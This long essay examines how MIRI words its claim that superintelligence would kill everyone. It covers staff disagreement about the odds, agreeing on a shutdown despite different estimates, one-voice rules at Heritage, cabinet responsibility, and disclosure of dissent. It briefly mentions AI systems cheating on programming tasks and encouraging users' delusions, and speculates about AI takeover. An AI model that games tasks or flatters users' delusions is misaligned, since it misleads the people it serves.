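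The gloss corrects the impression only of people who hear it. How badly the title misleads everyone else depends on who is speaking. If Soares is 97 per cent sure, a reader who takes him to be certain overestimates his confidence by three percentage points. If a spokesperson who is 70 per cent sure repeats the title as her own view, the same reader overestimates her confidence by thirty. The gloss was written for someone much more confident, so it doesn't excuse her. She could say "probably" whenever she speaks for herself.

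### Whether the wording goes beyond the evidence

A reader of Duleba's communications strategy had warned MIRI about this on LessWrong more than a year before the book appeared. He wanted MIRI to replace "if we build it we all die" with the claim that "alignment might be very difficult, so we should have a very sound safety case" before anyone builds agents smarter than humans. He thought nobody could rationally be more than 99 per cent sure of something so theoretical. He expected opponents to mock MIRI for overestimating its knowledge or accuse it of deliberate deception, and other people who warn about AI to lose credibility too. He suggested telling the public that some experts put the danger at 99 per cent and others at 1 per cent, so nobody really knows.

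A MIRI staff member, speaking personally, replied that the blunt claim requires only that companies are on course to build superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment, not that alignment is hard. The staff member later conceded that the claim would be false if ordinary training produced aligned systems by default. They also said that MIRI speaks for itself, not for a scientific consensus, and that if its leaders are sure, it would be dishonest for MIRI to say "we're really not sure". The reader admitted that he had probably exaggerated MIRI's claims, and that he had not seen Yudkowsky use figures like 99.9 per cent for some time.

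The reply about dishonesty is a good objection to the wording he proposed. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent could say "might be very difficult", and the phrase would hide the view of someone who puts it at 95. But the reply is no reason to avoid "almost certainly", which would be both honest and blunt. Jon Wolfsthal, a former national security adviser in the White House, wrote in his endorsement of the book that superhuman AI "would almost certainly lead to global human annihilation".

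In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares reprints Wolfsthal's endorsement and argues against "carefully couched" language. He is mainly criticizing people who fear extinction but talk to politicians about job losses or bioterrorism because they think those subjects sound more respectable. He calls this dishonest and says audiences notice. This is a fair criticism of changing the subject, but it doesn't apply to someone who says "almost certainly", because that person is still talking about extinction.

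Soares also objects to people not saying how worried they are, and gives Geoffrey Hinton as an example. He told Greenberg that Hinton warns world leaders of at least a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone, though his personal figure is nearer 50, and that Hinton lowers it partly out of respect for colleagues who disagree. But moving towards the views of informed colleagues can be reasonable, since their disagreement is some evidence of a mistake in one's own argument. Hinton can honestly give either figure if he says whether it includes this adjustment. Readers cannot tell from the book's title whether its confidence already allows for the chance that well-informed critics are right.

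Some reviewers doubted that the evidence justifies the confidence. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the central thesis unproven because it depends on three questions that the authors do not settle and perhaps cannot:

- How hard is alignment?
- Would a misaligned AI succeed in overthrowing humanity?
- What will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system?

Suppose a reader gives the pessimistic answer to each of the three questions a 90 per cent chance, assuming the pessimistic answers to the others. Her credence in catastrophe is then 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, she would need to average more than 98 per cent on each question. Harms's warning about arguments in stages applies here too, but near certainty about the conclusion still requires near certainty about every step it depends on.

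Collier argues that the confidence only makes sense if AI jumps suddenly from below human ability to far above it, because otherwise people would have more than one chance to get alignment right. The book gives this idea two sentences in its introduction and does not defend it. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments don't depend on a sudden jump. If he is right, the book still needs the claim that years of work with weaker systems would not change the outcome, and Shlegeris found that claim almost undefended.

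Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes the broader complaint that the book's title leads people to expect evidence, whereas the book supplies parables, analogies and theory that nobody can test. Mechanize is a company that wants to automate work with AI, so it has a commercial interest in the question.

Greenberg put it to Soares that climate scientists have data and models, while people who worry about AI have hand-waving arguments. Soares replied that the problems we face aren't always fair. He imagined citizens testing a would-be dictator by letting him run a mock village for a week. A benevolent man and a patient tyrant would both behave well, so the citizens would learn almost nothing about what either would do with an army. Similarly, the helpfulness of today's chatbots fits both the theory that AI cares about people and the theory that it has strange drives which happen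 to produce helpful behaviour in training.

This is a good reason not to trust AI just because it behaves well now. But a test that would come out the same under both theories leaves the citizens as unsure as they were before about whether the man is a tyrant. To justify near certainty, Soares relies on theoretical arguments about training, on the analogy with human evolution, and on cases where AI systems have cheated on programming tasks or encouraged users' delusions. He adds, rightly, that the people racing to build superintelligence should have to show that it is safe. But their failure to show this would not establish that everyone will die.

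### Who can endorse the title

When the book came out, Shapira posted a *Statement of Support for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* on LessWrong, so that people who agreed with it could see how many others did. He defined support for the book as thinking that its thesis was "likely, or at least all-too-plausibly right", that the world would be better if it became a huge bestseller, and that MIRI's work deserved more attention.

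An earlier version of the statement had used a threshold of 15 per cent. One commenter called this an absurd way to state the book's thesis, which was much stronger, and asked why Shapira hadn't chosen 80 or 95. Shapira replaced the threshold with the book's wording about current techniques and current understanding. The statement's thesis was now as strong as the book's, but a supporter only had to find it "all-too-plausibly" right. Another commenter said he couldn't tell whether he agreed without knowing what probabilities that phrase implied. Shapira suggested that people in that position could leave themselves out of the count or flip a coin.

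The commenters who gave numbers took themselves to be endorsing rather different things:

- One put the chance of an AI takeover at 45 per cent and the chance of human extinction after a takeover at 30, which makes 13.5 per cent for extinction by that route. He was "basically on the fence".
- Another put his p(doom) at about 60 per cent, which the best known safety techniques might reduce by 10 or 15 points. He called the title "more true than not", though a skim of the book had not impressed him.
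- A third gave a superintelligence at least an 80 per cent chance of taking over if someone builds an AI with the abilities of current language models and the general competence of a bright 12-year-old. He endorsed the title with an amendment, that very lucky humans might survive with as much control over their lives as stray dogs have.

If Mandelkern and Dorst are right, the person at 60 per cent has done nothing wrong, since he believes the title and doesn't need to be sure of it. Under the knowledge norm, he should not state it flatly. His comment included his number, so readers could see how confident he was. But anyone who only counted supporters would group him with people at 98 per cent.

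The most persistent critic of the statement objected that "supporting" a book can only be a show of allegiance, and that counting supporters would encourage groupthink. Shapira replied that the 2023 statement on extinction risk had also shown the public what many experts already believed. The critic suggested quoting claims from the book and letting people assign a probability to each one. Shapira added a poll to the comments, but it had "agree" and "disagree" buttons instead of probabilities.

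## Agreeing on a shutdown while disagreeing about the odds

Someone can be unsure whether the book's title is true and still be sure that he wants a shutdown. The title is a claim about what will happen, to which people can assign any probability from 0 to 100 per cent, while the shutdown is a position on what governments should do. An organization can adopt that position by a vote, and a member who voted against it can still work for it. Voting that extinction is 95 per cent likely, however, wouldn't change how likely each member thinks it is.

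### Sharing a conclusion without sharing the reasons

In an *incompletely theorized agreement*, people agree on an outcome, and perhaps a modest reason for it, without agreeing on the deeper theory behind it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994). For example, people may support the same law protecting endangered species, some because they believe in a duty to nature, others because they worry about ecological stability, and still others because they hope obscure species will yield medicines.

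Sunstein also describes how the seven members of the United States Sentencing Commission wrote guidelines for judges. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to choose sentences that would best deter crime, but nobody had the data to do this in detail. The commission dropped both theories and based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past.

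Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply the idea to AI policy. They propose that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its long-term dangers work together on policies both want, such as limits on military AI. They warn that the agreement must be specific. Endorsing "responsible AI development" may only hide their disagreement, whereas a certification scheme with named safety tests commits them to something.

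*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues for MIRI's governance team, sets out a version of the shutdown MIRI demands. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require official approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. These limits are specific enough that two researchers can both support them even if one thinks catastrophe is much more likely than the other does.

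### How different odds can support the same demand

A simple calculation with invented figures for harms and benefits shows how this works. Suppose everything at stake is worth 100 points, and a catastrophe would destroy all of it. A shutdown halves the risk of catastrophe, but it loses 10 points whatever happens because it delays medicines and other benefits of AI.

Someone who puts the risk without a shutdown at 66 per cent expects a shutdown to save 33 points, which is well worth 10. Someone at 98 per cent expects it to save 49. Someone at 10 per cent expects it to save only 5, so she opposes it. The dividing line is 20 per cent, where the expected saving exactly equals the cost. (The 66 and 98 are the lowest and highest MIRI answers to Bensinger's 2021 question about deployers' intentions, treated here as if they were estimates of this risk.)

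In general, the dividing line is the cost of a shutdown divided by the share of the risk that it removes. With the cost still at 10 points, it moves as follows:

| Share of the risk a shutdown removes | Worth having above | Person at 10% | Person at 66% | Person at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% | Opposes | Supports | Supports |
| 50% | 20% | Opposes | Supports | Supports |
| 12% | about 83% | Opposes | Opposes | Supports |
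| 5% | no level of risk | Opposes | Opposes | Opposes |

The people at 66 and 98 per cent therefore agree on a shutdown as long as they both expect it to work reasonably well. If they think it would remove only 12 per cent of the risk, the difference between their estimates matters again.

The case for a shutdown depends on what it would sacrifice as well as how much it would reduce the risk. If it sacrificed 2 points and halved the risk, it would be worth having at any risk above 4 per cent, and the person at 10 per cent would join the other two in supporting it. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 per cent chance of extinction, a figure they attribute to many experts, is enough to justify a halt. They point out that governments take stringent precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, such as those in the nuclear industry. They also admit that a halt would give up useful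 AI, impose costs on industry and create some openings for authoritarian rule. At a risk of 10 per cent, even a halt that removed all the danger would save only 10 points, so anyone who accepts their argument has to value those losses at less than a tenth of everything at stake.

People who agree on the facts can disagree about that value. Two readers did so in the comments on the LessWrong post *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*. One, thinking of the very long future, wrote that delaying AGI by ten years would be a good deal even if it raised the chance of aligning AI by only 0.1 per cent. The other replied that most people care far more about themselves, their children and their grandchildren, and that a ten-year delay could greatly change many people's odds of survival.

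Two colleagues can also agree on the odds and disagree about the policy. Suppose both put the risk at 70 per cent. One expects a treaty to halve it, a cut of 35 points. The other expects reckless governments to keep developing AI in secret, so that a treaty cuts the risk by only a tenth, or 7 points, too little to outweigh the treaty's harms. A reader in the same LessWrong discussion said that someone with a high p(doom) may think government involvement would make things worse, and someone with a low one may think it would help. Another reader favoured a globally enforced pause and reported that many people around him did too, some with a p(doom) of only 10 to 20 per cent.

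Even colleagues who agree on both the risk and the policy may want their organization to do different things. Suppose a shutdown would halve a 70 per cent risk, and its drawbacks are as bad as 10 points of risk, so its net benefit is 25 points. A campaign that makes a shutdown four percentage points more likely is then worth one point. A colleague who thinks spending the same money on research would cut the risk by two points will prefer research, but will prefer the campaign if they expect research to cut it by only half a point. Thiergart's dissent in 2024 was this sort of disagreement about strategy.

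### What a shared demand allows an organization to say

If everyone entitled to set MIRI's demands wants a shutdown, MIRI can honestly say that it wants one, even if some of them put the risk at 66 per cent and others at 98. The demand doesn't state a probability. A listener can correctly infer that the people behind it think the danger is serious.

Offering the agreement itself as evidence would be riskier, for example by telling a senator that everyone at the institute supports a shutdown. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) criticizes the principle that society should prefer one option to another whenever all its members do. He calls an agreement *spurious* if people have the same preference for different reasons, and thinks policymakers need not defer to such an agreement.

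Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler illustrate the problem with two men who want to fight a duel, each at least 85 per cent sure that he will win. Their chances of winning can't add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least one of them is badly wrong. If they settled on a single estimate of who would win, at least one would refuse to fight. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) extends the worry to people who accept the same range of probabilities, because their agreement can be superficial if each relies on a different probability within that range.

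The colleagues at 66 and 98 per cent are in a better position than the duellists, because any estimate they might settle on between those figures is above 20 per cent, so both would still want a shutdown. An alliance between someone who fears that superintelligence is three years away and someone who thinks AI is an overhyped waste of electricity would not have this advantage. At least one of them is wrong about what AI can do, and might stop wanting a shutdown on finding out.

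Mongin's own standard is stricter, since he wants people to agree on their reasons as well as their preference. But he is writing about what a policymaker should conclude from other people's preferences. His argument gives the senator a reason to ask the staff why they want a shutdown, without making their joint demand dishonest.

Agreements of this kind can also break down later. Stix and Maas call them brittle, because people who have not examined their disagreements may not know which future question will divide them. If an advance in alignment cut everyone's odds of catastrophe to a tenth, the person at 98 per cent (odds of 49 to 1) would fall to 83 per cent (4.9 to 1), and the person at 66 per cent would fall to about 16. With the dividing line at 20 per cent, the first would want to keep the shutdown and the second would want to end it. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to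 last for decades, so this is a practical problem for a government deciding whether to sign.

### When the prediction has to do the persuading

The argument so far is a good defence of a united demand, but not of the prediction that MIRI attaches to it. Suppose three engineers agree that a bridge should close, although one puts the chance of collapse this year at 30 per cent and the others put it at 5. They can honestly sign a notice that reads "Bridge closed", but agreeing to close it doesn't make it honest to write "This bridge will collapse this year".

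The prediction matters more because MIRI doesn't expect lawmakers to act on the demand alone. Duleba wrote that they will pass and enforce strong enough laws "if and only if" they understand that building misaligned smarter-than-human systems will kill everyone. If that is right, lawmakers have to believe the prediction before they will do what MIRI asks, and agreement within MIRI about the shutdown gives them no reason to believe it. One of the LessWrong readers accepted that an organization that supports a policy because of its p(doom) should provide evidence for that estimate.

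Duleba's sentence is about *misaligned* systems, which makes it easier for the more optimistic people at MIRI to accept. A researcher with some hope for alignment may still be nearly certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. But a lawmaker who believes only this has too little reason to want a shutdown. If she is 95 per cent sure of this and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that companies will build a misaligned superintelligence, she puts the risk at 9.5 per cent, which is below the dividing line with the invented figures. To want a shutdown, she also has to believe that companies will probably build superintelligence and fail to align it, and some people at MIRI are reportedly more hopeful about alignment than their leaders.

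Soares ties the demand to extinction because he thinks the reason for a law shapes its contents. He argues in the book's online supplement that laws written for deepfakes or AI-assisted bioterrorism would differ considerably from those needed to stop superintelligence, though he allows that overlapping concerns could bring in some support. He is right that reasons affect what a law contains. A minister who wanted a halt only to protect jobs might settle for wage subsidies. But to get the right law, MIRI only has to name extinction as the danger, which it can do while saying that the chance is 70 per cent or that its staff disagree about the odds.

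Lawmakers also probably do not need to believe the prediction before they act. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to motivate a halt, and that people who do not worry about misalignment may support one because of concerns about unemployment or war. Soares reprints an endorsement from Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led the Pentagon's joint AI centre. Shanahan is sceptical that AI is heading towards human extinction, but says the book's proposals for global guardrails "deserve serious consideration". He stops well short of supporting a shutdown and is no longer in office, but he was willing to consider strong measures without accepting the prediction.

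One historical example gives some support to both sides. Stix and Maas describe how scientists in the 1950s and 1960s campaigned against missile defence systems and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. The scientists agreed closely on concrete policy goals, which suggests that a shared demand is powerful. They also taught officials a new way of thinking about nuclear deterrence, much as Duleba hopes to change what lawmakers understand about AI. The example doesn't show that the officials had to become certain of anything.

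If Duleba's "only if" is right, MIRI has a strong incentive to sound surer than some of its staff are. Otherwise, it could make a more cautious prediction and lose little.

### Two ways to word the demand

MIRI could say, "We favour a halt, for differing reasons." Everyone who favours a halt could sign this, whatever odds they put on extinction, and it would stay true if a discovery changed one signatory's mind about AI. Critics would find it hard to accuse the signatories of claiming to know the future. But a minister reading it would not learn what the danger is, what the halt has to prevent or when it could safely end. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5 per cent and mainly fears unemployment could sign it too. If MIRI's leaders are nearly certain that AI will kill everyone, this wording would hide their most important belief, and Duleba's complaint about watered-down messages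 would apply to MIRI.

Sunstein defends this kind of reticence mainly for judges, who must decide many cases quickly alongside colleagues with different philosophies. He sees no taboo on appealing to grand theories in democratic politics. A campaign group can take as long as it needs to explain its position, so it has less excuse than a court for leaving its reasons out.

The alternative is to say, "We favour a halt because everyone will otherwise die." The minister then learns what the danger is and why a weak compromise would not be enough, and she can ask other experts about the claim. But fewer people at MIRI could honestly sign this statement, and if the prediction came to look doubtful, the case for a halt would weaken too, even though a much smaller risk might still justify one.

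The word "otherwise" implies that somebody will build superintelligence unless there is a halt. This makes the claim stronger than the central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so someone could accept the book's claim and be less sure of this one.

MIRI tried something in between when it summarized its case for donors at the end of 2024. It wrote that superintelligence built too early is "likely to cause an extinction-grade catastrophe" and that, since humanity is nowhere near ready, "we shouldn't build it". This gives the reason for the demand, and someone who puts the odds at 66 per cent and someone who puts them at 98 could both sign it. The same update also called catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments act, which would suit the second person much better than the first.

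## What members who disagree may say in public

An employee who puts the odds of catastrophe at 66 per cent could sign the milder of MIRI's statements to donors but might balk at the stronger one. Whether she may tell a journalist so depends on her employer's rules. Organizations handle this in four main ways:

- Under a *one-voice rule*, members may not publicly contradict the organizational position.
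- Under *collective responsibility*, members argue in private, defend the decision in public, and resign if they can't.
- With *signed dissents*, the organization issues an official decision and publishes members' objections to it under their names.
- With *no institutional position*, the organization publishes its members' work, but authors speak only for themselves.

### One voice at the Heritage Foundation

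The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, says in *Why We Speak with One Voice* that its employees "always publicly advocate for a single, unified position". The foundation says this makes its specialists work out how their proposals fit together, so that economic policy takes account of families and family policy takes account of cost. It says the rule also lets all staff push for the same thing when an opportunity arises, and shows donors what they are paying for. The foundation says it encourages robust debate before it settles on a position.

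In Reason's *The Book That Explains the Heritage Foundation Meltdown* (2026), a former scholar described the ideal version of speaking with one voice. The experts on a subject meet and argue until they reach a common view, then agree not to contradict it under a Heritage byline. This is close to Gilbert's joint acceptance, because even a scholar who loses the argument has helped form the position.

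In May 2022, Luke Coffey, who led the Heritage Foundation's work on Ukraine, tweeted in support of a $40 billion aid bill. According to The Dispatch's *Partisanship Over Policy at the Heritage Foundation*, he claims that senior leaders ordered him to delete the tweet within a day. Heritage Action, the foundation's lobbying arm, had come out against the bill without consulting him. Alexis Mrachek, who worked on Russia, said that Heritage Action had contradicted the existing one-voice policy and so created a new one that she was not allowed to contradict. Both left within months. Coffey said that after everything he had written on the subject, he "couldn't be truthful and honest" if he stayed. James Carafano, who headed the foreign policy team, denied that the policy had changed and said the bill contained wasteful spending.

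A larger dispute began in late October 2025, when the foundation's president, Kevin Roberts, published a video defending the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. Carlson had interviewed Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist, in a friendly way. A senior employee told Reason that under the one-voice policy, a president who announces a position "implicates everybody down the chain".

Roberts apologized at a staff meeting on 5 November. The Washington Free Beacon's *‘I Made A Mistake’*, based on a video of the meeting, reports that he blamed his former chief of staff for writing the script and leading him to believe that colleagues had approved it. Robert Rector, who had worked at the foundation for 47 years, told Roberts in front of everyone that the conservative movement had to expel antisemites. Staff could therefore disagree internally, as the policy promises, but the chief operating officer warned that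 the foundation would fire anyone it caught leaking.

Andrew Hale, a trade analyst who later resigned, gave a harsher account of the meeting in Jewish Insider's *Senior Heritage staffer quits, joins Pence’s Advancing American Freedom* (2026). He said he bit his tongue while others challenged Roberts, that those people suffered retaliation, and that staff were then told to leave if they disagreed. A Heritage executive quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) said the foundation had always welcomed debate but that loyalty to the institution was not negotiable.

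More than a dozen employees left the Heritage Foundation over one weekend in December for Advancing American Freedom, a group founded by former vice president Mike Pence. That group said they included Heritage's entire legal, economic and data teams, according to Bloomberg Government's *Heritage Foundation Suffers Defections as MAGA Tensions Grow* (2025). Newsmax's *Heritage Foundation Continues to See Major Departures* (2026) reported that more than 60 senior staff, fellows and trustees had left by February 2026. Heritage said the number was closer to 30.

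Besides the one-voice rule, people who left cited antisemitism, the treatment of critics and a retreat from free-market principles. Hale said he could live with changes of policy. But the rule made the dispute harder to tolerate, because a scholar could not publish her disagreement with Roberts and keep working there.

Several former employees told Reason that earlier presidents had let the experts debate a position first, but that Roberts decided alone. If they are right, the foundation moved from something like joint acceptance to the authority account without changing its rule. Readers of its website could not tell whether "Heritage believes" described a view its specialists had worked out together or Roberts's own opinion.

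### The British cabinet and resignation

British ministers also have to defend an agreed position, but by convention a minister who can't support it should resign, as the Institute for Government's *Collective responsibility* explains. The UK government's *Ministerial Code* (October 2025) lets ministers disagree in private but expects "a united front" once the government has decided. Cabinet decisions bind every member of the government, and ministers may not disclose what any of them thought beforehand.

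John Healey resigned as defence secretary on 11 June 2026. In his letter to the prime minister, printed in *John Healey resigns as defence secretary* (2026), he wrote that the government's planned defence investment "falls well short of what is required". He blamed the Treasury for not committing enough money and said he had no other option, according to Civil Service World's *John Healey quits as defence secretary* (2026). The public learned what he objected to and that he thought the issue was worth resigning over, which an anonymous leak could not have shown.

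The Ministerial Code also requires ministers to be truthful with Parliament, and expects those who knowingly mislead it to offer to resign. A minister can defend a decision she opposed and still be truthful, because defending it is different from claiming to have favoured it. If she argued in private for higher defence spending, she may still explain why the government chose a lower figure. Members of Parliament know the convention and won't treat her support as evidence of what she thinks. But she would be lying if she told them she had always considered the figure right.

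Prime ministers can also suspend the rule. In 2016 David Cameron let ministers campaign on either side of the referendum on leaving the European Union, although the government supported remaining. They still had to support the government on everything else, including other European business. Later that year ministers could keep their own positions on a third runway at Heathrow.

Enforcement depends on the prime minister's strength. Theresa May did not discipline Boris Johnson, her foreign secretary, for setting out positions that were not government policy. In March 2019, eight cabinet ministers voted against a government motion on delaying Brexit. The Institute for Government warns that leaks discourage ministers from speaking honestly in cabinet and that visible splits help the opposition.

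MIRI could apply the cabinet's rule to its shutdown demand, because cabinet decisions and the demand are both about what to do. The rule is much less suitable for a forecast, since nobody can believe something out of loyalty. Cameron's exception suggests that MIRI could ask its staff to support the shutdown in public but leave them free to give their own forecasts.

Resignation is also harder on a researcher than on a minister. Healey gave up his office but kept his seat in Parliament, which gave him a salary and a place to speak. A junior researcher who resigned over a sentence on MIRI's website would lose her income, and few people would hear why.

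### Courts that publish their disagreements

Judges on the United States Supreme Court can dissent publicly without leaving. In *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), which established a right to same-sex marriage throughout the country, Anthony Kennedy wrote for a majority of five, and each of the four dissenters wrote his own opinion. Officials had to follow the ruling despite the dissents. Chief Justice John Roberts, one of the dissenters, objected that judges had taken the question away from voters, and wrote that whether same-sex marriage was a good idea was not the court's concern. Readers can see how many judges disagreed, who they were and what they disagreed about.

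A judge who agrees with the result for different reasons can write a *concurrence*. Similarly, two MIRI colleagues who both want a shutdown but put the odds of catastrophe at 66 and 98 per cent could sign the same demand and each add a paragraph on their own estimate.

Courts sometimes prefer to speak with one voice too. Before the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), Chief Justice Earl Warren worked to make the decision unanimous, partly because he feared that a dissent would encourage resistance in the South. Stanley Reed had been inclined to dissent but joined the others. A judge can reasonably change his vote for the sake of unanimity, because the vote helps decide what the court will order. But a researcher who raised her estimate from 66 to 98 per cent so that her institute could announce a unanimous forecast would be misreporting her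 belief.

### Leaving views to named authors

The American Enterprise Institute, another conservative think tank in Washington, avoids the problem by taking no institutional positions. Its publications carry a notice of this policy, which also attributes the views to the author. According to The Dispatch, the institute and two similar ones, Cato and Hudson, let their scholars disagree with each other and often encourage them to. Coffey moved to Hudson after he left Heritage.

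Roberts replied that Heritage needs one voice because, unlike those institutes, it spends its resources on "effecting change in our world". He has a point, since an institute without a position can't campaign for a bill in its own name, although its scholars can. MIRI could not give up all institutional positions and still demand a shutdown as an organization, but it could take no position on forecasts and leave those to individual staff.

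The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes separate forecasts under its members' names. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for an *automated coder*, an AI that could take over all the programming at a leading AI company, was mid-2028, while his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. Publishing only the average, mid-2029, would have hidden the two-year gap. Separate forecasts also let either of them change his mind without the group having to reverse an official position.

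In 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass humans. Many readers took the title as the authors' joint prediction of when this would happen. The authors later explained that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. When they published later dates, some news reports described this as a retreat from 2027.

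The most likely year in a forecast can differ from the median. Suppose, for example, that a forecaster gives 2026 a 5 per cent chance, 2027 a 20 per cent chance, 2028 a 15 per cent chance and 2029 a 12 per cent chance, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, and she gives a 75 per cent chance that the event comes after 2027. A reader who knew only a title naming 2027 would expect the event much too soon. Publishing individual forecasts does little for people who see only the headline, and the same applies to people who see only the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

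### What MIRI's staff do in practice

MIRI does not appear to have published a policy on what its staff may say in public, so outsiders have to infer one from how staff behave.

Thiergart's objection to putting policy and communications ahead of research is the nearest thing MIRI has to a signed dissent. The first footnote of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* thanks her for her thoughts on the post, so Bourgon had consulted her before he published it. He printed her objection in full in a footnote to the sentence she disputed. That footnote is easy to miss because it begins only "Lisa comments", and Bourgon did not reply to her objection. Even so, most organizations would have left it out. But her dissent was about strategy, and MIRI has not published a similar one about the odds of catastrophe.

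MIRI's staff behave more like scholars at an institute with no position when they discuss the odds. Stewart gave his own figures on a podcast, and the host told listeners that Stewart was not speaking for MIRI. Staff who comment on LessWrong add similar disclaimers. One guessed that Soares would put the chance of a misaligned AI leaving humanity a small future of its own at less than 10 per cent, but added that "he can speak for himself".

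The closest thing to a rule on public disagreement is Bensinger's 2022 statement that MIRI did not dictate its researchers' p(doom). He added that researchers could choose their own direction without approval from Yudkowsky or Soares. In the same exchange, he opposed holding people who share a high p(doom) to a stricter standard than people who share a low one, because it might make them censor themselves. He said that both are claims about the world. By that reasoning, a MIRI employee whose p(doom) is 40 per cent should be as free to say so as one whose p(doom) is 95 per cent.

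MIRI's arrangement resembles Cameron's exception, in that the organization makes one demand while its staff give their own odds. But Bensinger was describing researchers at MIRI before it began campaigning. A writer hired since then to produce its public material may have less freedom. The arrangement has also had little testing, because no current employee seems to have publicly given odds far below those of MIRI's leaders. An employee who wanted to tell a senator "40 per cent" would have no written rule on whether she could.

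### Whether one voice is worth its costs

A single voice has advantages for a campaign. Legislators know what the organization wants, and its staff don't contradict each other in meetings. Opponents also have fewer splits to exploit. If a MIRI researcher put the chance of everyone dying at 60 per cent while Soares sounded nearly certain, an AI company's lobbyist could tell a committee that even MIRI's own people think the danger is exaggerated. The researcher could answer that 60 per cent is reason enough for a shutdown, but the committee might hear only the lobbyist.

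These advantages come mostly from agreeing on the demand. Two people can lobby for the same treaty while giving different probabilities, just as Kokotajlo and Lifland can work together with medians two years apart.

The rule does more harm when it also covers what people believe. Some doubters will stay silent. Bryan Riley, a trade analyst at Heritage until 2017, told The Dispatch that he kept quiet during the 2016 election to avoid clashing with Donald Trump's views. Other doubters will leave, as Coffey did. Neither group has to lie, but their silence or departure makes the organization look more united than its members were. Those who stay and recite the official forecast as their own are lying if they don't believe it.

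Mistakes are also harder to correct when staff stay silent. A longtime reader, commenting on the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, recalled arguing with MIRI in 2011, when he thought it was overconfident that it could quickly build advanced AI and align it. He now suspected MIRI was too confident that alignment is hard, and he feared that if it was wrong, everyone else calling for a pause would lose credibility too. He put the chance of doom from failed alignment at about half, which he considered more than enough to justify a pause. MIRI needs to hear from any staff who share his doubt, and a rule against voicing it in public would probably make them warier of voicing it in private too.

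A one-voice rule is therefore reasonable for the shutdown demand, as long as staff have a say in it first. For the forecast, the rule's drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

### Leaving the strongest sentence to those who believe it

MIRI may not need a rule if people avoid saying things they don't believe. The staff member who reported that some colleagues were less worried expected those colleagues to avoid saying that AI will kill everyone by default. This is a decent practice for individuals because nobody has to lie or get permission.

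It works less well for the organization as a whole, partly because people disagree about how sure a speaker must be to say honestly that a misaligned AI takeover would kill everyone. The staff member's limit was a 10 per cent chance that some humans would survive, whereas a critic in the same discussion thought more than 75 per cent confidence was enough. If people at MIRI use both standards, listeners can't tell which one a speaker is following.

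The rule also skews what the public hears, even if everyone follows it. Suppose the five MIRI respondents to Bensinger's 2021 survey had been estimating the chance of extinction, and only those above 90 per cent were willing to use the strongest sentence. The public would hear it from the two respondents at 96 and 98 per cent, who average 97, while all five average 80. Listeners would overestimate the group's confidence even though both speakers were honest.

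A writer on the communications team may not be able to leave the sentence to somebody else, because putting "we believe" on an unsigned page may be part of her job. She can decline only if she trusts that refusing won't count against her, and Hale's account of Heritage shows why an employee might not trust this. There is no evidence of such pressure at MIRI, but it could easily assure staff in writing that they may refuse without penalty.

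Colleagues with lower probability estimates therefore need to be free to say something like "I put it at 60 per cent, and I still want the shutdown," rather than just stay quiet. Stewart came close to saying this in his interview with Shapira, but few of his colleagues have given their own figure.

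## What audiences are owed about internal disagreement

Outsiders will learn how much opinion at MIRI varies only if MIRI tells them. The argument that it should tell them has three premises:

1. Audiences treat agreement among an expert organization's members as evidence that what it says is true.
2. If the organization hides dissent, this evidence looks stronger than it is.
3. An organization that can easily correct such an impression should do so.

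Organizations should therefore disclose *material disagreement*, meaning disagreement that would change what a reasonable audience believes or does if it knew of it. A quarrel about a book's cover is not material, but a disagreement may well be if half of an institute's researchers put a risk at 60 per cent while its website implies near certainty.

A panel of scientists faced this choice in the 1950s, when it had to recommend a maximum acceptable dose of radiation, a question that was both technically difficult and political. Beatty (2006), in *Masking Disagreement among Experts*, describes how the panel's members weighed the benefits of consensus against those of reporting accurately how much they disagreed, and about what. Concern for their credibility and authority influenced the result. Experts *mask* disagreement when they publicly endorse a position as jointly accepted and keep their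 differences to themselves. On Gilbert's account of group belief, such a panel may really believe what it announces. But an official who has to set a safety limit still needs to know whether the members' estimates differ by a factor of two or a factor of a hundred.

### How much ten people's agreement is worth

Suppose a senator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Ten researchers who studied the question without consulting each other then tell her that it would. Each is twice as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false, so each statement doubles her odds. Ten doublings multiply her odds by 1,024, to about 114 to 1, which is a probability of about 99 per cent.

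Now suppose that only two leaders worked out the answer, and the other eight let them speak for the group. The senator's odds then double only twice, to 4 to 9, or 31 per cent. "We believe" could appear on the institute's website in either case. If she reads it as ten separate judgments when there were only two, she will be almost certain of something that, on her evidence, is probably false.

Hidden dissent has a similar effect. If seven researchers endorse the claim and three reject it, and each endorsement doubles a reader's odds that it is true while each rejection halves them, her odds should double only four times overall.

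| What is behind "we believe" | Her odds are multiplied by | Her credence should be |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent researchers agree | 1,024 | 99% |
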